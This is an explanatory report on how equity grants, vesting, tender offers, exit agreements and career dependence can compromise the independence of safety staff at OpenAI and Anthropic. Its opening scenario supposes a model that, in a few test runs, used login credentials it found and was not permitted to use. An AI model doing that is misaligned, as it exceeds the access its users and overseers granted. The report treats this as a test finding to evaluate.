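# Equity pay, career dependence and the independence of AI safety officers

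## What independence requires of a safety officer

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ people to judge whether those systems are safe to train, use internally or release. In this report, a "safety officer" is anyone at such a company who assesses these risks and advises or decides on limits, whatever their job title. Most safety officers hold shares in the company that profits from a release, answer to its chief executive and would look for their next job among its competitors. They are independent if they can judge a risk, act on that judgement and speak about it without suffering a personal loss imposed by those who gain from going ahead.

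Suppose a safety officer at a private AI company runs a last round of tests a week before the release of a new model. In four runs out of two hundred, the model uses login credentials that it found during a task and had no permission to use. The cause may be a flaw in the test environment or a tendency that will show up in thousands of customers' systems. Finding out would take about three weeks. The sales staff have promised customers a date, and a competitor is about to release something similar. The officer must decide whether to recommend a delay.

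Safety concerns can delay a valuable product. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, indefinitely postponed a model scheduled for release the following week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported. Anyone would have been able to download the model, and OpenAI could not have taken it back. A year later, after internal evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in another unreleased model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an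 era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it did so because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. In both cases, though, the company's leadership accepted the concern and announced the delay itself, so we can learn little from either about an officer whose superiors disagree with her.

The officer with the four bad runs needs to be independent in her judgment, her actions and what she says. She can lose her independence in any one of these and keep it in the other two.

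A safety officer judges the evidence before any conversation with a manager. The evidence is ambiguous, and an officer who would lose money or standing through a delay may attribute the four runs to a fault in the test without noticing that the prospect of loss influenced that judgment. The company's files would show no rejected recommendation or dispute, only a test report with a reassuring note. Outsiders will find this kind of failure very hard to detect, and a rule against retaliation does nothing to prevent it, because nobody has retaliated.

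Acting means turning the judgement into a recommendation, an appeal to someone more senior or a block, depending on the powers of the post. An officer may be sure that the problem is real and still keep it out of her report because the person who would read it also decides her promotion. Formal powers can help. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend, which can stop the company's own staff from using it. The officer then doesn't have to ask for a halt, because a failed test triggers one. However, somebody still has to choose the test and decide what counts as failing, and that person would have to judge the four ambiguous runs. An officer can still be independent if the chief executive overrules her, perhaps for sound reasons, provided that she loses nothing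 by having made the recommendation.

If her superiors overrule her and release the model, she may want to tell the board of directors, a regulator, outside researchers or the public. The company has a serious argument against this, because it has legitimate secrets and the details of a dangerous capability can help an attacker. A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. At the start of October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relayed a spokesperson's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the view of Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. OpenAI identified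 neither the information nor the recipient, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers exposed a danger, gave away a legitimate secret or did both. OpenAI investigated the alleged breach of its own procedures and imposed the penalty, although it had an interest in the outcome.

### How AI companies pay their staff

What an officer stands to lose depends on how her employer pays her. Technical staff at the leading AI companies usually receive a cash salary and an equity grant, which is a promise of shares, or similar rights, in the employer. The grant is often worth more than the salary.

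Vesting is the schedule on which granted equity becomes the employee's own, and an employee who leaves loses whatever has not vested. At technology start-ups, the schedule has traditionally begun with a waiting period called a cliff. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the usual form, in which nothing vests for a year and then the first 25% of the grant vests. If a grant of 4,000 shares vests evenly over four years with such a cliff, an employee who leaves or is dismissed in the eleventh month gets nothing. If she leaves at the end of the second year, she keeps 2,000 shares and forfeits the other 2,000.

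A vesting cliff particularly exposes a new safety officer, who could lose her entire grant over a dispute about one release in her first months. OpenAI has removed that risk. It cut the wait from the industry's standard 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping the requirement altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which added that Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the aim was to let new employees take risks "without fear of being let go before accessing their first chunk of equity". Carta attributes the change to competition for research talent, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had safety disputes in mind. But the stated aim implies that people are more cautious when dismissal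 would mean losing equity. An officer in her second year still has that reason for caution, because she would forfeit all her unvested equity if dismissed.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's employees held profit participation units (PPUs) rather than ordinary shares. Investors put money into a for-profit subsidiary in return for a share of its profits. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* explains that PPUs took the place of the stock options and restricted stock units that other technology companies grant. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the unit vests. A PPU was a claim on profits that OpenAI might make one day, so its value depended on what other people expected those profits to be.

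OpenAI's old structure also capped investors' profits at 100 times the value of their original holding, and anything above that would have gone to its nonprofit parent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the caps are gone and that employees, investors and the nonprofit foundation all now hold regular equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, current and former employees and investors together held 47% of the company when the restructuring closed, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price is above a set level after 15 years. Any limit the caps placed on an OpenAI safety officer's stake is therefore gone, and the nonprofit that oversees her company also gains when the share price rises.

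Even vested equity is hard to sell while a company is private. The shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so an employee has no ready buyers or published price, and the company's rules commonly require its consent to a transfer. Most staff have to wait until the company arranges a sale or lists its shares. OpenAI was still private in November 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to list the following year, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had no public market for its main class of shares before its initial public offering (IPO), according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Trading began on 19 November 2026.

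Listing loosened the restrictions on Anthropic's staff selling their shares but did not end them. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Most of them must then use a 10b5-1 plan, a written commitment that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. The policy is a sensible way to reduce the risk of insider trading by people who see test results before the public does. However, it prevents an officer who finds a problem a week before a release from deciding to sell then, so if her recommendation lowers the share price, she bears the loss on all the shares she still holds.

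The sums can be very large. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a reported total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, an average of about $44 million each. A few hundred very large holdings raise that average. But Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, which relays estimates that CNN took from a marketplace for private shares, puts about 2,800 employees above $10 million, so the median employee would also be above that amount. These estimates are of the shares' paper value, and they do not separate safety staff from other employees.

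### Four ties to the company

An equity stake can affect both a safety officer's judgement and her willingness to act on it. When a delay would lower the company's value, everyone with the standing to call for one would lose money, and that can influence how they read an ambiguous test result. Even an officer whose judgement is unaffected can work out how much she may lose by recommending a delay. This is the reasoning behind a proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash.

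A private company's control over share sales also ties people to it, even after their shares have fully vested. A former employee may own all her shares outright and still depend on the company for the chance to sell them. If the company decides who may take part in a sale, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This mainly discourages her from speaking out, and the pressure can last for years after she leaves. It also makes current safety officers less free to act, since a manager whom an officer opposes this month may have a say in next month's sale.

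Exit contracts threaten almost nothing except a safety officer's freedom to speak. A company asks an employee to sign one when she leaves, often to release legal claims and accept further duties. One such duty is a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public facts. OpenAI's former exit agreements also put vested equity at stake, so departing staff risked losing what they had already earned. These contracts take effect just when a person no longer answers to a manager and could otherwise speak most freely.

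The remaining tie is the officer's reporting line and career, which most threatens her ability to act. Her superior can reject her recommendation, reassign her or leave her out of the next decision. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. The merger may bring safety staff into projects earlier, when changes are easier to make, but it also lets one executive settle a disagreement between the two groups before it reaches anyone else. Career dependence means relying on the company, or on firms like it, for promotion, references and the next job. Because this pressure extends beyond her present employer, it also threatens her freedom to speak. Over time it may affect her judgment too, if people who rarely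 object are the ones who advance.

Some companies have loosened these ties for the people who oversee them. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees it intends to be "financially disinterested" and who can elect a majority of its directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic thus accepts that people who oversee the company should not profit from its decisions. But the trustees and directors rely on employees to run the tests and report the results, and nearly all of those employees hold valuable shares.

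### Existing safety posts and the naval comparison

Several existing jobs fit the description of a safety officer, including evaluators who measure what a model can do, red-teamers who attack it to find weaknesses, alignment researchers who advise on whether it will behave as intended, and executives who lead these groups or help approve releases. Their powers differ a good deal. A tester may only be able to report a result, while an executive may be able to stop a launch.

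Banks and other regulated firms would place comparable staff in a control function, such as risk, compliance or internal audit, which checks the business rather than runs it. AI safety teams only partly fit that model, because safety work also improves the product. For example, OpenAI credits new safety training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and it then tests that resistance internally and externally. Where the same team develops safety techniques and tests them, an officer may end up checking something that she or her closest colleagues built.

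Naval Reactors, the US government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, offers a comparison from outside the AI industry. Its authority rests on an executive order and on statute. Private firms do much of the work. Two private shipyards build all of the country's nuclear-powered ships, and a contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, designs and buys the major components of their propulsion plants. Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* explains that a headquarters staff of nuclear experts makes all major technical decisions, including those on design, procurement and maintenance, while on-site representatives monitor the laboratories, shipyards and prime contractors. These officials are employed and paid by the government, not the contractors, and receive no shares in the firms whose work they may hold up. They are still not neutral, because their office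 needs working ships and directs the programme that it checks.

No one has shown that any post at an AI company matches that of a Naval Reactors official. An AI safety officer may have similar expertise and, where a blocking test exists, some similar power, but the company whose work she checks pays her and can dismiss her.

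## How an equity stake puts a price on saying no

The officer with the four ambiguous test runs owns part of the company whose launch she may hold up. If she recommends a delay, her shares may lose value and she may lose her job, along with any equity that has not vested. On the other hand, the delay may prevent an accident that would have hurt the shares more. A short formula combines these amounts:

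C = (f − q·d)·V + p·((1 − f)·U + W)

C is the expected cost to her, in dollars, of recommending a delay that the company then adopts. The first term covers her shares. Her whole stake, vested and unvested, is worth V, and the delay reduces the company's value by a fraction f. But with probability q the delay prevents an accident that would have destroyed a fraction d of that value, so on average it also saves a fraction q·d. The second term covers her job. Her recommendation raises the chance that the company removes her by p. If it does, she loses her unvested equity U, by then worth (1 − f)·U, and a year's cash pay W while she looks for another job.

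The figures in this table are invented. One column describes a short delay to a single release, and the other a decision to stop competing to build the most advanced models, often called leaving the race.

| | Delaying one release | Leaving the race |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stake, V | $6 million | $6 million |
| Unvested part, U | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| A year's cash pay, W | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
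| Value lost through delay, f | 5% | 60% |
| Chance that delay averts an accident, q | 2% | 2% |
| Value the accident would destroy, d | 50% | 50% |
| Added chance of removal, p | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss on shares | $240,000 | $3,540,000 |
| Expected loss through removal | $277,500 | $140,000 |
| Total cost, C | $517,500 | $3,680,000 |

Delaying one release costs this officer more than a year of her cash pay, and over half of that cost comes from the risk to her job. Even if her superiors meant to ignore her and the shares kept their value, a 10% risk of losing $2.9 million in unvested equity and pay would still be an expected loss of $290,000. If the company left the race, almost all of her loss would come from the fall in the value of her shares.

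A 5% fall in the share price is small for a young company. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, a drop of about 13% within hours. An officer would certainly notice being dismissed, but she might hardly notice the effect of one delay among such swings.

Stock options can make a safety officer's percentage loss larger than the percentage fall in the share price. If she can buy shares at $60 and they trade at $80, her gain is $20 a share. A 5% fall in the price, to $76, cuts that gain to $16, a loss of 20%. A colleague who joined years earlier and can buy at $3 would lose only about 5% of her gain. The recent recruit therefore loses more for each dollar her options are worth, although the colleague's options are probably worth much more in total.

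### When equity favours caution

Owning shares can also give an officer a reason to delay a release. A shareholder loses money if an accident ruins the company, so a delay protects her stake whenever q·d exceeds f. In the single-release example, she estimates that a delay has a 2% chance of averting an accident. That chance would have to be above 10% for the delay to benefit her financially, or above roughly 19% once she counts the risk to her job.

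Leaving the race would lose her money however likely the accident was. Even if she were certain that continuing would cause it, stopping would cost the company 60% of its value to avoid a 50% loss, leaving her $740,000 worse off.

The formula also has no term for harm to people outside the company. Suppose one fault would leak the company's trade secrets, and another would help criminals empty the bank accounts of thousands of people who had never used its products. If both would lower the share price equally, she has the same financial reason to object to each. Lawsuits and regulation can make the company pay for more of the damage, which raises d. But d cannot exceed 100%, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, ten times as much damage would cost her nothing more.

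An officer may still say no, even though it would cost her C. She may have a strong conscience, or enough money already that another half a million dollars matters little to her. We need studies of other professions to learn how far such sums sway people's judgement. Arithmetic shows only that the pressure on an officer is greatest when saying no would cost the company most.

### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold

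The hypothetical stake of $6 million is modest next to the widely reported average of $44 million per employee at Anthropic's listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) sets out the calculation behind that average. At the end of September 2026, there were 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. Multiplying the total by the $83 offer price and dividing by 5,300 employees gives about $44 million. This leaves out any shares that employees already own outright. It also ignores what they must pay to exercise their options, but at an average of $2.91 a share, that lowers the figure by only about $1 million.

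Much of this wealth depends on staying. Option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, leaving $46 billion unvested, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, which draws on Reuters. According to NDTV Profit, holders of the restricted stock units had not yet met the service condition on the day of the listing, and at the offer price those units were worth about $85 billion. On this rough count, staff would have forfeited some $130 billion by leaving, or about $25 million each on average. The corresponding figure in the worked example, U, is a tenth of that average.

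The company's filing does not show how the equity is divided among individuals, and outside estimates differ widely. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) cites a CNBC figure of at least 400. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Hill estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, would hold more than $1 million, Mint reported. Part of the gap may arise because Sacra counted only vested equity. Reuters could not verify either firm's estimates, which rest on models of hiring, vesting and past sales.

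When someone joined may affect the value of her equity more than her rank does. VCCircle reports that options granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, compared with $1.30 for those granted in 2024. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very junior early employees should do better than senior people who arrived just before the listing. Even a 2024 advertisement for an administrative post described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Two safety officers with the same duties may therefore stand to lose very different amounts of money if they recommend a delay, and the one who knows the company better may well stand to lose more.

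Much less is public about individual stakes at OpenAI, which is still private. In a 2024 debate about safety staff's pay, one participant informally estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned around $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. If that was about right, four years of such grants would have come to more than $2 million before any rise in the share price.

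### Founders who decide on safety

At Anthropic, some of the largest shareholders also make the safety decisions. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, internal experts assess its models and draft a report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) lists model evaluation and risk reduction among Kaplan's current responsibilities.

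Kaplan held about 239 million shares after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Christopher Olah, a co-founder who leads research into how models work internally, held slightly more, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, slightly less. Fore puts each founder's fortune at about $19.9 billion at the offer price. A 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them around $1 billion.

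The same policy sets a much stricter rule for outsiders. When Anthropic commissions an external review of a risk report, neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individuals who carry out the review, nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. No co-founder could therefore serve as an external reviewer of a report that Amodei approves. There is a reasonable argument for treating the two roles differently, since executives have to weigh risks against benefits and a reviewer only has to judge the analysis. Anthropic also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway. But in other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the trust and the board learn of it afterwards.

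The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, each would personally bear about $200 million of that $1 billion loss, and the causes they support would bear the rest. This should weaken any wish for private gain. But they may still care about the share price, because a founder who hopes to fund medical research or safety work has an unselfish reason to want the shares to rise.

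Large shareholders can still choose delay. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. On the day of the listing, he had promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the company, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it sometimes does things he appreciates "including at substantial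 cost", though he considers its safety culture inadequate.

The pause is good evidence that a $20 billion stake does not make caution impossible. It is much weaker evidence about employees, who cannot order a delay. Amodei would also remain extremely rich even if the shares fell sharply. And the leadership may have judged an accident likely and damaging enough for a pause to protect the company's value, in which case their financial interest and their concern for safety both favored a pause.

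### Cash or equity for risk evaluators

An essay published in 2024 proposed that AI companies pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity. It argued that, although people had once devised elaborate schemes for controlling advanced AI, companies were failing at something much more basic. They were paying nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including those who decided whether new models were safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if a company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job was to warn of danger would lose a great deal of money by doing so. Companies could remove this conflict by changing how they paid a fairly small group.

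Paying the officer only in cash sets V and U in the formula to zero. Suppose she had always received $1.25 million a year in cash instead of equity, on top of her $400,000 salary. Her only expected loss would be $165,000, from a 10% chance of losing $1.65 million. That is about a third of what delaying one release would cost her with equity, and less than a twentieth of what leaving the race would cost her. With cash pay, she expects to lose the same amount whether the company delays a release or leaves the race, so her loss no longer rises with the cost of her advice to the company.

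One objection in the comments was that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. When someone calls for a delay that will cost her half a million dollars, her colleagues have good reason to think she means it. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is believable because an insincere person would not accept the loss. An evaluator on a fixed cash salary loses less money by raising the alarm, and the staff whose shares will fall may take her less seriously.

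This argument has some force, but the cost that makes a warning more believable also makes warnings rarer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 planned releases are dangerous (these figures are also invented). Evaluators who hold equity warn about 50 of the dangerous releases and 9 of the safe ones, so about 85% of their warnings are correct, but they miss 50 dangerous releases. Evaluators paid in cash warn about 90 of the dangerous releases and 90 of the safe ones, so only half of their warnings are correct, but they miss just 10 dangerous releases. Cash is clearly safer if managers would act on a warning that has an even chance of being right, but the extra warnings achieve nothing if managers would ignore them.

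The other objection was that different pay could make evaluators look like a rival camp, loyal to AI safety and not to the company. Evaluators who are paid like everyone else remain ordinary members of staff, and their colleagues may accept an unwelcome decision more readily from one of their own. The commenter who raised both objections still favoured cash, given how AI companies work in practice. He thought normal equity would make sense if all evaluators were incorruptible altruists, but noted that others would then learn less from their sacrifice, because people who do not care about money give up little when they lose it.

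Another participant replied that neither loyalty nor sacrifice should affect the outcome. An evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as possible, and the company should then take the action it chose in advance for that level of risk. If managers need to see an evaluator suffer before they believe her, the company's risk management is, in this participant's view, already broken. The first commenter agreed with this ideal but did not expect to see it in practice, and added that choosing the right actions in advance is difficult even under good conditions.

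Their disagreement is about where warnings fail. Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity should help if they are talking themselves out of raising concerns, but if executives are dismissing the concerns they raise, changing the evaluators' pay could do little or even make things worse.

Any such scheme would also have to define who counts as a risk evaluator. Red-teamers and evaluation staff are obvious candidates, but executives have more influence over the final decision and usually hold far more equity. One commenter would have preferred to remove equity from all technical and policy staff, so that more people could look at the risks without a financial reason to play them down. A narrower rule would cost much less but would make it harder for staff to move between evaluation and other work. The same commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought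 about huge improvements in the world. That would reward caution directly, but someone would have to decide when the condition had been met, perhaps many years later.

### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written extensively about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the argument for cash when he joined Anthropic and accepted that the conflict of interest was real. Employees who influence the company's choices between safety and commercial success lose money when they choose safety, and they could lose a great deal from a decision such as dropping out of the AI race. He thought this could distort a safety evaluation without the evaluator noticing, or lead someone who saw the risks clearly to put a shareholder's interests above the world's. He considered the problem worst among leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence.

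Carlsmith nevertheless planned to accept the equity, at least for the time being. One of his main reasons was that he could give money away. He thought many people sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, should be glad that various Anthropic employees, including some leaders and safety staff, had not refused equity. But he said this depended on how much those employees actually donated and to what.

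Anthropic's matching scheme strengthens and complicates this argument. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 may pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much, according to Mint. Later arrivals may pledge up to a quarter for an equal match. If an early employee pledges $1.75 million, charities stand to receive $7 million. If the company's contribution also rises and falls with the share price, a 5% fall would reduce that total by $350,000. An officer who plans to give her money away may therefore feel more pressure to protect the share price than one who plans to keep it, and may find it easier to justify giving in to that pressure.

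Carlsmith also valued the security the money would give him, the support for his family, and the freedom to choose later jobs or pay for his own projects. This is a serious point in favour of high pay, because someone who no longer needs a salary can resign or speak out more easily. But that freedom comes from money they can spend, and they still depend on their employer's success while limits on selling keep most of their wealth in its shares.

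He pointed out that refusing equity would not have made him independent either. An employee who draws only a salary may hesitate to cause trouble for fear of losing it, or because they dislike making colleagues angry. The $165,000 cost that remains for the officer paid in cash represents the fear of losing salary, but changing the form of pay would not remove the reluctance to anger colleagues.

Carlsmith was unsure which general rule would be best, and he separated several that people tend to confuse. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable with that of their colleagues. It could also pay safety staff less, but he thought this would drive away able researchers who care about both safety and money. Or people outside the companies could press individual safety researchers to give up their equity while the companies changed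 nothing. This puts the whole cost on the researchers most willing to listen and leaves the leaders' larger stakes untouched.

He recognised that he had a conflict of interest even before any equity vested, because he expected to receive it if he stayed. His reasoning is unusually candid, but the conflict also affects his decision to accept that conflict, because he stood to gain from deciding to take the shares. He said he would keep the question open and might later give up or sell his equity.

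### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested, so he gave up his entire grant. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

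Giving up his shares removed one reason to doubt him. Sceptics often suspect that AI companies and their staff exaggerate the power of their models to impress investors, but an employee who gives up his shares does not profit from such publicity. Mills contrasted him with other AI researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. His case resembles the costly signal in the debate about cash, although he was announcing his own departure and not asking colleagues to stop a release.

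However, Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. This gives little reason to doubt his sincerity. A stake in one AI company can give its owner a reason to criticise a rival, but Coxon attacked both companies. He also suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary, which could reduce the value of his shares. The equity may have made his decision easier, though, because he had more than his savings when he left.

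The value of the grant Coxon lost is not public. If it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, with the first six months' portion vesting all at once, he would have kept $500,000 by waiting another two months. The other $3.5 million would have depended on his staying for years at a company whose work he had come to oppose. Someone who has already decided to leave therefore loses only the next portion to vest by going at once, rather than the whole grant.

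Coxon was also not a safety officer. Mint reported that he spent his three years at the two companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He did not have to decide whether a test result justified a delay, and he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His warning was about what competitive pressure might lead companies to do later, so it is not evidence either way about whether equity had distorted Anthropic's safety assessments.

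Coxon's resignation shows that the prospect of losing equity does not stop everyone. The Associated Press also reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, so staying at the company did not silence everyone. But outsiders cannot count the people who shared his fears and waited for their shares to vest, or who convinced themselves that the fears were exaggerated. The companies have some of the records needed to look for these people, and could compare how many safety staff resign or formally object in the two months before a large vesting date and in the two months after it. A jump just after the date would suggest that people had been waiting for the money. The comparison would still miss anyone whose judgement had changed so much that they no longer saw a reason to object.

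## Tender offers and the company's control over when staff can sell

Jacob Coxon gave up shares that had not vested. Employees who stay at a private company until their shares vest still depend on the company for a chance to sell them. This is usually a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors or the company.

### How a tender offer works

The company first decides when to hold a tender offer. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI told staff in 2024 it would try to hold a sale about once a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing. The company then finds a buyer and agrees a price, often the one investors paid in the latest funding round. It also decides which holders qualify and how much each may sell. Holders receive the terms and some financial information,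 and US rules give them at least 20 business days to respond. Those who want to sell choose an amount, sign an agreement to transfer the shares and wait for payment.

The sale of OpenAI shares to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, followed this pattern at the end of 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, reported that SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock. Holders had until 24 December to decide, and each could sell up to $10 million. Only equity granted more than two years earlier qualified. About 400 current and former employees held such equity. OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff, so most of them could sell nothing.

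In its exit paperwork, OpenAI warned departing staff that they could not take part in future share sales unless they signed documents that included a general release of legal claims. CNBC found that sellers also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". The company itself would therefore judge whether a critic had broken its rules.

A sale is oversubscribed when holders offer more shares than the buyer wants, so some holders sell less than they offered. In the SoftBank sale, the eligible stock was worth $2 billion, and as much as $400 million of it could have gone unsold. OpenAI gave current employees priority and assured each that they could sell the full $10 million. Former employees would share what was left, with a guaranteed minimum of $2 million each.

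Suppose that the safety officer with the four bad test runs had left before this sale with $3.5 million of eligible shares, and that all current and former staff wanted to sell all their shares. Suppose current staff held $1.3 billion and former staff $700 million (an invented split). Current staff would sell all of theirs, which would leave $300 million for former staff, about 43% of what they offered. She would be able to sell $1.5 million, and the guarantee would raise that to $2 million. If she had stayed, she could have sold the whole $3.5 million.

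### Why access matters after shares have vested

Now suppose she wants to publicly criticise the company's safety work. Nobody has threatened her, but she thinks speaking out would add 10 percentage points to the chance that the company leaves her out of its next sale. She would accept 30% less for her shares to have the money now rather than at some unknown date, so missing the sale would cost her the equivalent of $1.05 million. The added risk of missing it therefore has an expected cost of $105,000. That is far less than she would risk if the company could cancel her shares, as OpenAI once threatened in its exit papers. But she would face the same choice before every sale until the company went public.

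This can happen even if the company has never excluded a critic, because she only has to be unsure how it will use its discretion. In May 2024 a former OpenAI employee wrote to the company that he and others needed more answers before they could feel "safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity". He asked under what circumstances, if any, it would exclude someone from a sale. He told CNBC he had received no reply, and OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

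OpenAI said in its defence that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed on leaving. CNBC described no case of the company excluding someone for criticising it. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company also decided who was eligible, and an equal price is little help to someone who can sell only a fifth as much as her former colleagues.

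Being unable to sell could also benefit an officer financially. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in the SoftBank sale and at $852 billion in the summer of 2026. Each old share rose by less than the company's valuation because OpenAI issued new shares in between, but anyone who could not sell in 2024 would probably have become much richer by waiting. But the officer cannot know this in advance, and she may need the money for a house or to support herself while she looks for work.

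### OpenAI's rules before and after June 2024

Before June 2024, OpenAI set different terms for selling shares depending on where people worked. Former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two sales, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the tender offers, so OpenAI arranged separate transactions between them and a buyer.

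These rules could influence an officer well before she left. An officer with $10 million of vested shares could have sold them all in one sale while she was an employee. If she had resigned in protest a month earlier, she could have sold only $2 million at a time and would have needed five sales, or about five years at OpenAI's intended pace. Her safest course was therefore to stay quiet until she had sold her shares and then resign.

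OpenAI gave practical reasons for separating the groups. It did not want to delay the sale for current employees, and it wanted to know how much they would sell before promising terms to anyone else. The law also required it to give certain information to every buyer and seller in the same offer. In earlier sales, this information had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft, which OpenAI had good reason to keep from people working for its rivals. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases. None of OpenAI's reasons concerned safety or criticism, but safety researchers who leave one AI company often join another, so the rule on competitors would have applied to many of the people best able to judge OpenAI's work.

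Another clause let the company redeem a former employee's equity, which means buying it back without her agreement, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion". The company would pay "fair market value", and former employees worried that this could mean $0, because that was the value they had reported to the US tax authorities when they received their units. The $0 figure was probably less alarming than it sounded, because a claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes when an employee receives it and still be worth a great deal later. OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0. But even at a fair price, the company could have chosen when to buy the equity back, and the former employee would have lost any later gains.

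Later that month OpenAI changed most of this. According to CNBC, it set the same sales limit for current and former staff and let former employees who worked at competitors sell in its official offers. It also promised not to enforce any forced redemption at fair market value, and to rewrite its documents accordingly. The SoftBank sale suggests that OpenAI followed through, since Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, appeared to qualify for it.

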